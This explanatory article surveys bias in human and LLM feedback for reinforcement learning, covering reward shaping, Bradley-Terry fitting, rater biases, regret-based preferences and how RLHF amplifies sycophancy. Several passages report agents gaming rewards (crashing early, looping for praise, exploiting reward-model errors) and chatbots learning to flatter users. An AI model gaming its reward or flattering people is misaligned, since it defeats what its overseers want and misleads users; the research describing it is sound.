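# Bias in LLM feedback and in human feedback for reinforcement learning

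## What is feedback in reinforcement learning, and when is it biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and simulated cars. They now also use it on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by processing very large collections of human writing.

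A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a considerate lane change or a clear explanation, so engineers use feedback, which is a judgement of how well the program did, made by a person or, increasingly, an LLM. All feedback contains errors, and errors that are consistently in the same direction are biases. A program trained on biased feedback learns to do what the bias favours. Researchers disagree about whether people or LLMs are less biased, partly because they use the word "bias" loosely.

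### Agent, policy and reward

The program that learns is the agent, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Suppose the agent drives a simulated car on a multilane highway. At every step it receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and its policy picks an action: speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on. A reward function then assigns a number to that step. In highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, the usual reward function has one term for speed and one for crashes, as the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page sets out:

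reward = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights that the designer picks. With both weights at 1 and a speed range of 20 to 30 metres per second, a car doing 25 earns 0.5 for an uneventful step. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole drive. (Many methods also apply a discount factor, so that later rewards count for a little less.)

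Small choices in the reward function can have unintended effects. The simulator's designers forbid negative rewards because an agent that expects to lose points at every step may do better by crashing early. If each step gives a reward of −0.1, and a crash gives −1 and ends the drive, forty careful steps add up to −4, while an immediate crash gives a total of about −1.

Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task's own reward to guide learning. The agent trains on r + r̂, where r is the task's reward and r̂ is the addition. Designers like it because the informative part of a drive often comes late, when the car arrives or crashes, and hints along the way speed up learning. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the simulator's standard highway task gives a bonus of 0.1 for keeping to the right, which is close to such a hint, and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

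Shaping, which adds hints to the reward, can mislead an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them used shaping. One penalised lane changes, which discourages the agent from moving away when a nearby vehicle starts to swerve. They add that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so a designer may see faster progress and not notice the lower limit.

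One form of shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a designer can assign every state a value, called a potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward whenever it moves between states, without changing which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. Some researchers call this change "bias". For example, *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) says that rewards designed with an LLM's help often introduce bias into the original task.

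### Five routes from judgement to reward

Separating five routes is more useful for tracing where bias enters than sorting rewards by whether people or AI models supply them. Surveys tend to sort by supplier, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

A person can score the agent directly. In systems such as COACH and Deep TAMER, someone watches the agent and sends signals while it learns. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note the drawback that a person has to stay involved throughout.

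People can also compare a limited number of examples, which engineers use to fit a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which example people would prefer. The reward model then scores everything new that the agent does. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In robotics and games, the rater typically sees two short clips of behaviour and marks one as better or the two as equal (*RENEW*, 2026). With language models, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

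In the standard version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM makes the comparisons instead of humans, and the later steps stay the same. The main reasons to use it are that it is cheaper and faster. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, adds that model-generated data became good enough for this stage of training only with GPT-4-class models.

The LLM can also score behaviour directly, without comparisons or a fitted reward model. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues had a user describe the desired behaviour once, in a prompt. GPT-3 then judged the agent's behaviour against that prompt throughout training and returned the reward. In bargaining and other simple games, agents trained this way matched the users' objectives better than agents trained with reward functions from supervised learning. In *ZYN* (2023),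 the LLM answers a yes-no question about each piece of text.

Finally, an LLM can write the reward function as code. The procedure in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) is typical. One LLM lists the system's states and actions, another writes a batch of candidate reward functions in Python, and automatic tests catch code that fails to run. Code that runs can still be a poor reward function, so someone has to train an agent on the candidates and look at the result. Eureka, an influential system of this kind, sends training results back to the LLM and asks it to improve on the best candidate so far. *MLREF* (2026), a newer system, tests its final reward function by training from scratch for 20,000 epochs (rounds), repeated with five random seeds. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises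 such methods for often needing either human feedback or extensive search. An advantage of code is that a person can read it and find, for example, a line that penalises lane changes, whereas a preference inside a reward model or an LLM shows up only in its scores.

Some tasks can be scored without a human or AI judge. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code against its tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls these checks "verifiable rewards". Human and AI judges matter most where no such check exists or where the check misses something important.

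### From comparisons to scores

A comparison only records which of two things won, while the agent needs a number. Most RLHF systems get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each item has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that result unlikely.

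Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons show only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the formula's predictions unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two drives correctly even if both were dreadful, and the comparisons would not show that they were dreadful.

It also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for using other methods. If three raters rank three driving styles as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted model gives all three styles the same score, which hides the raters' disagreement.

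Training the agent against the reward model can amplify small faults in that model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" because the agent optimises the model's scores, which are only a stand-in for what people want. If the model overrates some feature, the agent will learn to produce more of it. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. This limits how much the agent can exploit the reward model's mistakes but doesn't correct them.

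### Noise and bias

Raters make mistakes of two kinds, and a little arithmetic separates them.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but a random 20% of labels are flipped because someone misread the question or clicked the wrong button. A gets the unflipped votes of its own supporters plus the flipped votes of B's supporters, which is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62 of the votes, so A still wins. Random flips like these are noise. They pull the result towards 50%, but they can't push it past 50% if fewer than half of the labels flip.

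Suppose the raters never click the wrong button, and A is better than B by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Without distortion, A would win 62% of the time. But B is longer, and the raters have a bias toward length, crediting long answers with an extra 1.0 whatever they contain. The gap that determines their choices is then 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so A wins only 38% of the time.

With a single label the two cases may be hard to tell apart. They separate as labels accumulate, as the chance that A wins a majority of independent labels shows:

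| Labels collected | Random flips (A gets 62%) | Bonus for length (A gets 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | under 1% |

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random noise, but if the labels are biased, it only increases confidence in the wrong answer. A large dataset or close agreement among raters is therefore no evidence against bias, since raters who share a bias will agree with each other. Similarly, asking an LLM the same question a hundred times averages out the variation between its replies but does not change any consistent bias.

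Noise also causes an error that more labels of the same quality won't fix. When noise turns a true split of 70 to 30 into 62 to 38, the corresponding score gap shrinks from about 0.85 to about 0.49. A reward model fitted to the noisy labels gets the order right but understates how much better A is.

Real preference data doesn't record which features of an answer the raters were rewarding. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements of LLM answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, but may have been rewarding its correctness, its length or its modest tone. The label is the same in all three cases, so a reward model can distinguish them only if those features vary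 separately in other comparisons.

### Biased relative to what?

The length example assumed that A really was better. In practice, someone has to define "better", and at least three standards are in use: a measurable task outcome, expert judgement, and the preferences of the people the behaviour affects.

Suppose a car makes the same highway trip twice. On the first drive it stays close behind a truck, overtakes at speed and arrives early and undamaged. On the second it keeps its distance and arrives three minutes later. The first drive has the better measured outcome, but a driving instructor would probably fail it because the truck could have braked at any moment. A passenger with a train to catch may be delighted with the fast drive, and the truck driver less pleased. An LLM that consistently prefers the fast drive is therefore accurate when judged by the measured outcome and biased when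 judged by the instructor's standard. When it is judged by the preferences of the people affected, the answer depends on whose preferences are used.

The first two standards can converge given enough data, because tailgating does cause crashes over thousands of drives, but the third may not converge with them. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that their values differ by region. In the noise example, the 30% who preferred B were not mistaken. If the aim is to serve everyone affected, a policy that always produces A fails that 30%, even if the reward model predicts the majority's preference perfectly.

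The standard available for judging feedback depends on the subject. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observe that RLHF's methods came from control theory, where ground truths exist and success can have a clear meaning, and that engineers then applied them to language, where values are much vaguer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* puts it more bluntly: "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." That seems fair for a poem, but a medical question often has a right answer, which a preference label can hide.

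In some robotics tasks, the measured outcome shows whether feedback is biased. *D&A* (2026) tested how well vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, score a robot's progress on its task. Their scores often indicated progress when the robot had made little or none, and did not clearly separate successful attempts from failed ones. The scores were also quite noisy, but the upward bias is more worrying because an agent could collect reward without finishing the task.

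A medical example shows how a reward function can look successful when judged on only one measure. *medR* (2026) had LLMs write reward code for treatment decisions, which was used to train agents on recorded patient data. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, GPT-5's code led to a score of 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. The researchers interpret this as the agent pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Both papers were promoting their own rival methods, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gaps, though the failures themselves are easy to understand.

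### The dispute in its simplest form

The argument against reward models is that they learn to predict raters' judgments, so an accurate model reproduces the raters' biases. In the length example, even a perfectly fitted model scores A half a point below B, and the agent then trains on those scores. Nazir and Banerjee, whose highway-driving experiment is one source of the dispute, argue that reward models inevitably inherit the biases in their data and may amplify them. They propose asking an off-the-shelf LLM for the feedback instead.

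One reply is that LLMs have biases of their own, so replacing human feedback with theirs exchanges one bias for another. Another is that LLMs lack knowledge of many specialised domains. Random guesses add only noise, so by the definition above, this ignorance causes bias only when the guesses follow a pattern, as when a model repeatedly judges that a stalled robot is making progress.

Nazir and Banerjee name missing domain knowledge as a limitation of LLMs, and they concede that LLMs pick up biases in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. They argue that people can audit these biases because they are systematic. That is reasonable, but repetition can't remove a systematic error, and an auditor can find it only by checking the LLM against something else, such as a crash record, an expert or the people in the other cars.

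The proposal also makes two changes at once, replacing the human judge with an LLM and removing the reward model fitted to the judge's feedback. The inheritance argument is about the judge. A person who prefers long answers also passes on that preference when scoring the agent directly, and a reward model fitted to an LLM's comparisons will inherit the LLM's biases. A fair test would have to vary the judge and the reward model separately.

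## What systematic errors do people make when they give feedback?

A reward model can only inherit a bias that its raters have. The clearest evidence of raters' biases comes from experiments in which people trained a simulated robot or animal, because the experimenters knew which behaviour was good and could compare people's feedback with it. Feedback on text is harder to study, since people often disagree about which answer is better.

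### More praise than punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could not give it instructions, only rewards between −1 and 1, which they sent by dragging a mouse up or down. The researchers paid them $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone after training.

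On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. To check whether this was simply because the robot was doing well, the researchers looked at the first quarter of training, long before it was behaving correctly. Most trainers were already giving more praise than punishment. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suspected that people gave up on punishment because the robot didn't visibly react to it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an extreme case from an earlier experiment with the game Tetris, in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing terribly.

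Generosity causes problems when the agent adds up rewards over time and the task has an end. It would be harmless if the agent only chose the action that scored highest at each moment. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk two steps to a door, and gives +1 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away from it. Walking straight there earns 2, and then the rewards stop. Stepping forward and back again earns 0.5, and the robot can repeat it forever. After five rounds it has 2.5, more than it would get for reaching the door. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. It is the reverse of the problem with the car that crashes early to escape a penalty at every step.

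One remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects had discounted human rewards much more heavily than programmed rewards usually are, often with a factor of around 0.75 per step instead of 0.9 or more. At 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% of its value, whereas at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. An agent that looks only at the next reward will walk to the door, because moving forward always earns a higher reward than moving back. But it cannot plan, so the trainer has to teach it every step. Another remedy is to remove the ending, so that rewards continue after the robot reaches the door and starts again. This reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, but the problem came back when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one.

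Trainers also seemed to use rewards to suggest future actions, which the learning algorithm was not able to interpret. In the cake experiment, they could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot to pick it up next. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on the robot's last action, so it reinforced that action instead.

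Timing causes a similar error. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. In that time, a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes another 6 to 24 decisions. The delay is a bias because nobody reacts early, but engineers know roughly how long it is and can easily correct it by shifting the feedback back in time.

### Scores that depend on what the agent did before

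Many algorithms assume that people will give the same action in the same situation about the same score each time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones, and scored every step on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

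The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. For the first two rounds, depending on the worker's group, it behaved badly (straight across the green), acceptably (around the green, but by a slow route) or well (the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the slow route, so all the workers were scoring the same first step, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

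| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people are scoring something close to the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

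Here V(s) is the return the agent can expect from situation s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. If the bad route is worth 0, the slow one 6 and the best one 10, then the slow route has an advantage of 6 for a dog that normally takes the bad route and −4 for a dog that normally takes the best one.

The formula does not fit the feedback perfectly. A dog that had always taken the slow route has an advantage of 0 when it does so again, yet workers gave it the lowest mean score. Perhaps they were comparing it with the fast route they had been asked to teach, or were losing patience. The difference between the "acceptable" and "good" groups was also not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that praise depends on improvement than that it follows the exact formula.

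Whether this counts as bias depends on how the engineer uses the scores. If she stores them as fixed rewards, she will be averaging +9.8 from one stage of training with −18.3 from another, although the two are incompatible. MacGlashan and colleagues instead designed COACH, which uses each score as an estimate of the advantage at that moment, and they used it to train five behaviours on a real robot. They argue that people teach well by praising partial successes early on and praising less once a habit has formed. That seems right, and it means that some of the apparent inconsistency in human feedback is information that an algorithm discards when it treats scores as fixed rewards.

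### Judging the decision or the outcome

Raters don't need a slider to make comparisons, but training a reward model on comparisons still requires an assumption about how people choose. For clips of behaviour, researchers usually assume that the rater prefers the clip with more total reward, so r(A) in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of the rewards in clip A.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) think it is wrong to assume that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. They give the example of two cars near a brick wall. The first is speeding towards the wall when its clip ends, just before the crash. The second is about to crash when its clip starts, but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because only the second car loses any reward during its clip. Most people would presumably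 still choose the second, because its driver did the best thing possible.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the most the agent could still earn from that point. Let a crash cost 50 and a scrape 1. The first car starts with 0 to lose, collects 0 and ends facing −50, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second starts with −1 as its best possible result, collects −1 and ends safe, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

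To test the idea, the researchers taught people on Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a grid with coins, roadblocks, a destination worth $50 and sheep that cost $50 to hit. They then collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing (lower is better). This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The gap is modest, and both models left a great deal unexplained. Stronger evidence for regret is that, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

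The participants were also better informed and more carefully screened than real raters would be. They had learned the true rewards in dollars, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely in a field they don't know.

An engineer who assumes that people choose by summed reward can infer the wrong rewards if they actually choose by regret. If the robot in the corridor gets a reward of −1 at every time step, whatever it does, until it goes through the door, its best possible return is −1 from one step away, −2 from two steps away, and so on. Stepping forward then has a regret of 0, waiting has a regret of 1 and stepping back has a regret of 2. A rater who follows the regret model will therefore prefer forward to waiting 73% of the time, and forward to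 back 88% of the time. An engineer who takes those percentages as evidence about reward will conclude that forward is worth 1 more than waiting and 2 more than stepping back, even though all three have the same reward.

Comparisons fix only differences, so the engineer's software could arrive at either of these results, among others:

| Action | True reward | Regret | Learned reward, version 1 | Learned reward, version 2 |
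|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wait | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Back | −1 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |

Both versions fit the raters' choices equally well. With version 1, the robot goes to the door because anything else brings a penalty. With version 2, it gets a reward of 0.5 per step for standing still, so it never leaves.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that treating the optimal advantage function as a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. The mistake even speeds up learning, because it amounts to the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF has worked so well with a poor model of how people choose.

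In practice, fitted functions only approximate version 1. The researchers ran 1,080 trials on small grid tasks, comparing agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the top-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 trials, and in 73 of those, which type of agent did better depended, as predicted, on whether an agent could find a loop with a positive total. A partial fix is to show raters clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0. In the corridor, a clip with one step through the door and one empty step has no regret, and neither does a clip with two steps forward, so raters will split evenly between them. This forces the reward for "forward" to 0. In the experiments, the longer clips moved the learned values towards 0 but not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards seeking or avoiding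 the end of a task often remains.

Version 1 also has a problem if someone moves the door to the other end of the corridor. The learned reward then penalises the robot for turning round, while the true reward of −1 per step still works.

When people choose based on regret, they are judging decisions, which is sensible. The bias enters when the engineer misinterprets their choices, so it would be odd to call this a human error. Instructions can also change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people trained to follow a particular model of preference gave answers that fitted it better. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal agents more often than leaving them untrained, while training them to use summed reward gave comparatively poor results. Such training may be harder outside the laboratory, because raters in ordinary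 projects don't have access to the true reward function.

Regret also depends on what the rater thinks would have happened next, and the rater may be wrong. Someone who believes the corridor door is locked will prefer the robot that waits. A reward model trained on that preference would learn that people dislike going through doors. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that feedback reflects people's beliefs about how an environment works as well as what they want, and that standard methods can treat a misconception as a preference. Misconceptions that most raters share bias the feedback, while those that differ from rater to rater mostly add noise.

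### Why people disagree about text

Nobody can compute V* for a poem or an answer about divorce law, so researchers who study ratings of text often measure how much raters agree. Measuring agreement can't reveal a preference that all the raters share, perhaps for answers that are long, confident, neatly formatted or in line with their own opinions. To detect such a preference, an experimenter has to vary the tone or length of an answer while keeping its content the same.

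Disagreement is still informative, because it has at least three possible causes. The item may be ambiguous, the raters may differ, or the wording of the task may push people one way or the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, and had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge them, two people per item. Each person judged the same material at two different times, once by rating each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two.

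Ambiguous items were probably not the main cause, because the items with large disagreements in one format mostly differed from those in the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2.

People's verdicts often changed with the format of the question. When two people made a direct choice, they gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. When one person's ratings were turned into a choice, it matched that person's own direct choice about as often, 60% of the time. These figures overstate the inconsistency a little, since many mismatches involved "no preference" on one side, and clear reversals made up only about 12%. After correcting for chance, self-agreement was also somewhat higher than agreement between people, at 0.50 against 0.40. Even so, engineers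 usually collect comparisons on the theory that they are more reliable than ratings, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence of that.

Some of these mismatches must be noise, such as lapses of attention and close calls, while a consistent effect of the wording would be a bias. We can't tell from the study how much of each there was, because nobody answered the same question in the same format twice. The instructions also asked raters to judge "quality" but deliberately left it undefined, to allow for personal interpretation. More specific instructions would probably produce more agreement, partly by replacing the raters' views of quality with those of whoever wrote the instructions.

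Engineers can also raise agreement by discarding the items that people disagree about most. Discarding about 13% of the items in the comparison data raised the chance-corrected agreement on scores from 0.43 to 0.72. Part of this increase is automatic, because the largest disagreements have been removed. Discarding these items improves the data if the disagreements came from misclicks, but if they came from differences in people's values, it removes the only evidence of those differences from the reward model's training data.

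### Majority labels and the people behind them

Taking a majority vote has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a detailed one. If five raters vote on each item and only the winner goes into the dataset, the short answer will win about 84% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the answers grows from 0.85 to about 1.64. If the 30% were mistakes, the vote has removed noise, but if they were real preferences, it has roughly doubled the apparent strength of the majority's preference. Keeping every label preserves the 70-30 split, though a single reward model will still give the short answer the higher score for everyone. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite earlier work arguing that pooled preference data can favour majority opinion and ignore minority preferences.

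The majority view in feedback data is the view of most of the raters. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers released by early 2023, including 50 that used human feedback to steer LLMs. Almost all of those 50 relied on crowd workers, hired through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI or Surge AI. In at least 13, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing prompts or evaluating results. When researchers used data from Reddit or Stack Overflow, the users of those sites became raters without knowing it. Most comparison tasks didn't let raters reject both answers, which Kirk and colleagues think may be a particular problem when raters are choosing the less harmful answer.

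Crowd workers work remotely, so a worker in a hurry can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The resulting label is recorded as human feedback but has an LLM's biases. Quality checks based on agreement are poorly suited to catching this. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that LLMs tended to agree with each other more than people did, and took this as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity. A batch of labels from workers who all used chatbots might therefore look unusually reliable. Such labels would also spoil any experiment that compares human feedback with LLM feedback, by making the two look more alike than they are.

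### When a difference in values looks like a bias

Kirk and colleagues object to the common assumption that preferences are stable, objective and the same for everyone. They argue that much of what engineers treat as error is legitimate disagreement. For example, two raters can disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a polite one without either making a mistake.

This is a good reply when feedback reflects taste or values, but not all feedback does. Praise for a hopeless Tetris player doesn't express a value that the player should learn to satisfy, and neither does a preference for waiting outside a door that the rater wrongly thinks is locked. One way to tell the cases apart is to give raters the fact they are missing and see whether they change their minds. A rater who learns that the door is unlocked will, but one who likes blunt answers has no mistake to correct. A liking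 for confident answers falls somewhere in between, because someone may enjoy the tone and still be annoyed to learn that the answer was wrong.

A dataset can also be biased when every labeler's preferences are legitimate. The 33 graduate students may have made no mistakes, but if an engineer used their labels to train a chatbot for the general public, the chatbot would learn what computer science students like.

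## Does a reward model trained on human feedback inherit its biases?

A reward model usually inherits a bias that most of its raters share, and training the agent can then turn a slight bias into a strong one. But a reward model can also average out individual raters' quirks and acquire biases that none of the raters have. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which means favouring what agrees with or flatters someone over what is correct.

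### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters slightly prefer bulleted lists, so that when two answers are equally good and only one is a list, they pick the list 62% of the time.

Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices. The simplest kind scores an answer by adding up points for its features. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting such a model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers, which finds the points per feature that best explain which answers won. A 62% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a list earns about 0.5 extra points.

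Finally, engineers train the agent to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting policy, or base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, base their analysis on the exact solution to this problem:

trained probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours reward, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker.

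Suppose the base policy writes lists 30% of the time and β is 4. The bonus multiplies the weight of every list by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The total weight of lists becomes 0.30 × 7.4 = 2.22, while the weight of other answers stays at 0.70. Lists now make up 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%, of answers.

| β | Share of answers that are lists |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
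| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Each rater compared two answers to one prompt, and none of them said how often the chatbot should write lists. Someone who likes an occasional list may be annoyed to get one three times out of four, but a comparison can't record that.

The effect also depends on the base policy. If it writes lists 1% of the time, the same bonus raises that share to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a chatbot that states a fact with high probability, whatever the user thinks, will rarely agree with a user who disputes it, so training has little agreement to amplify.

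Real training only approximates the formula, but research on answer length has found the same pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the human data. It also describes two methods for removing the reward for length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people did favour the longer answer, so some of the reward for length was justified.

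### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-known evidence that reward models inherit biases from human feedback comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices.

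Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But by the formula above, if answers with a feature win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, their share of all answers would rise from 30% to 53% at a β of 4.

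One difficulty with this result is that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an LLM to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test examples. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

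| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd workers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

(Figures are in percentage points.)

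In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was modest, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. These results count against the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because people like flattery.

The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will like the answer that agrees with it. That would explain the Arena result, since Arena users vote on their own conversations. But the three datasets also contain different prompts and different chatbots' answers, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

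### Biases that the raters don't have

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited labels but trained no reward models on them. They warn that a dataset full of valid claims could favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

A reward model can also learn to favor lists when raters don't. Suppose raters care only about thoroughness and prefer the more thorough answer 73% of the time. Suppose also that when only one of two answers is a list, the list is more thorough 75% of the time. Lists will then win 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 62% of those comparisons, as if raters mildly preferred lists. A reward model that detects bullet points easily and thoroughness poorly will give lists about 0.5 extra points. During training, the agent can then earn those points by reformatting thin answers as lists.

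In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by having an LLM rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. They made answers longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, they collected three people's votes on each of 100 pairs of answers and compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models.

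On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

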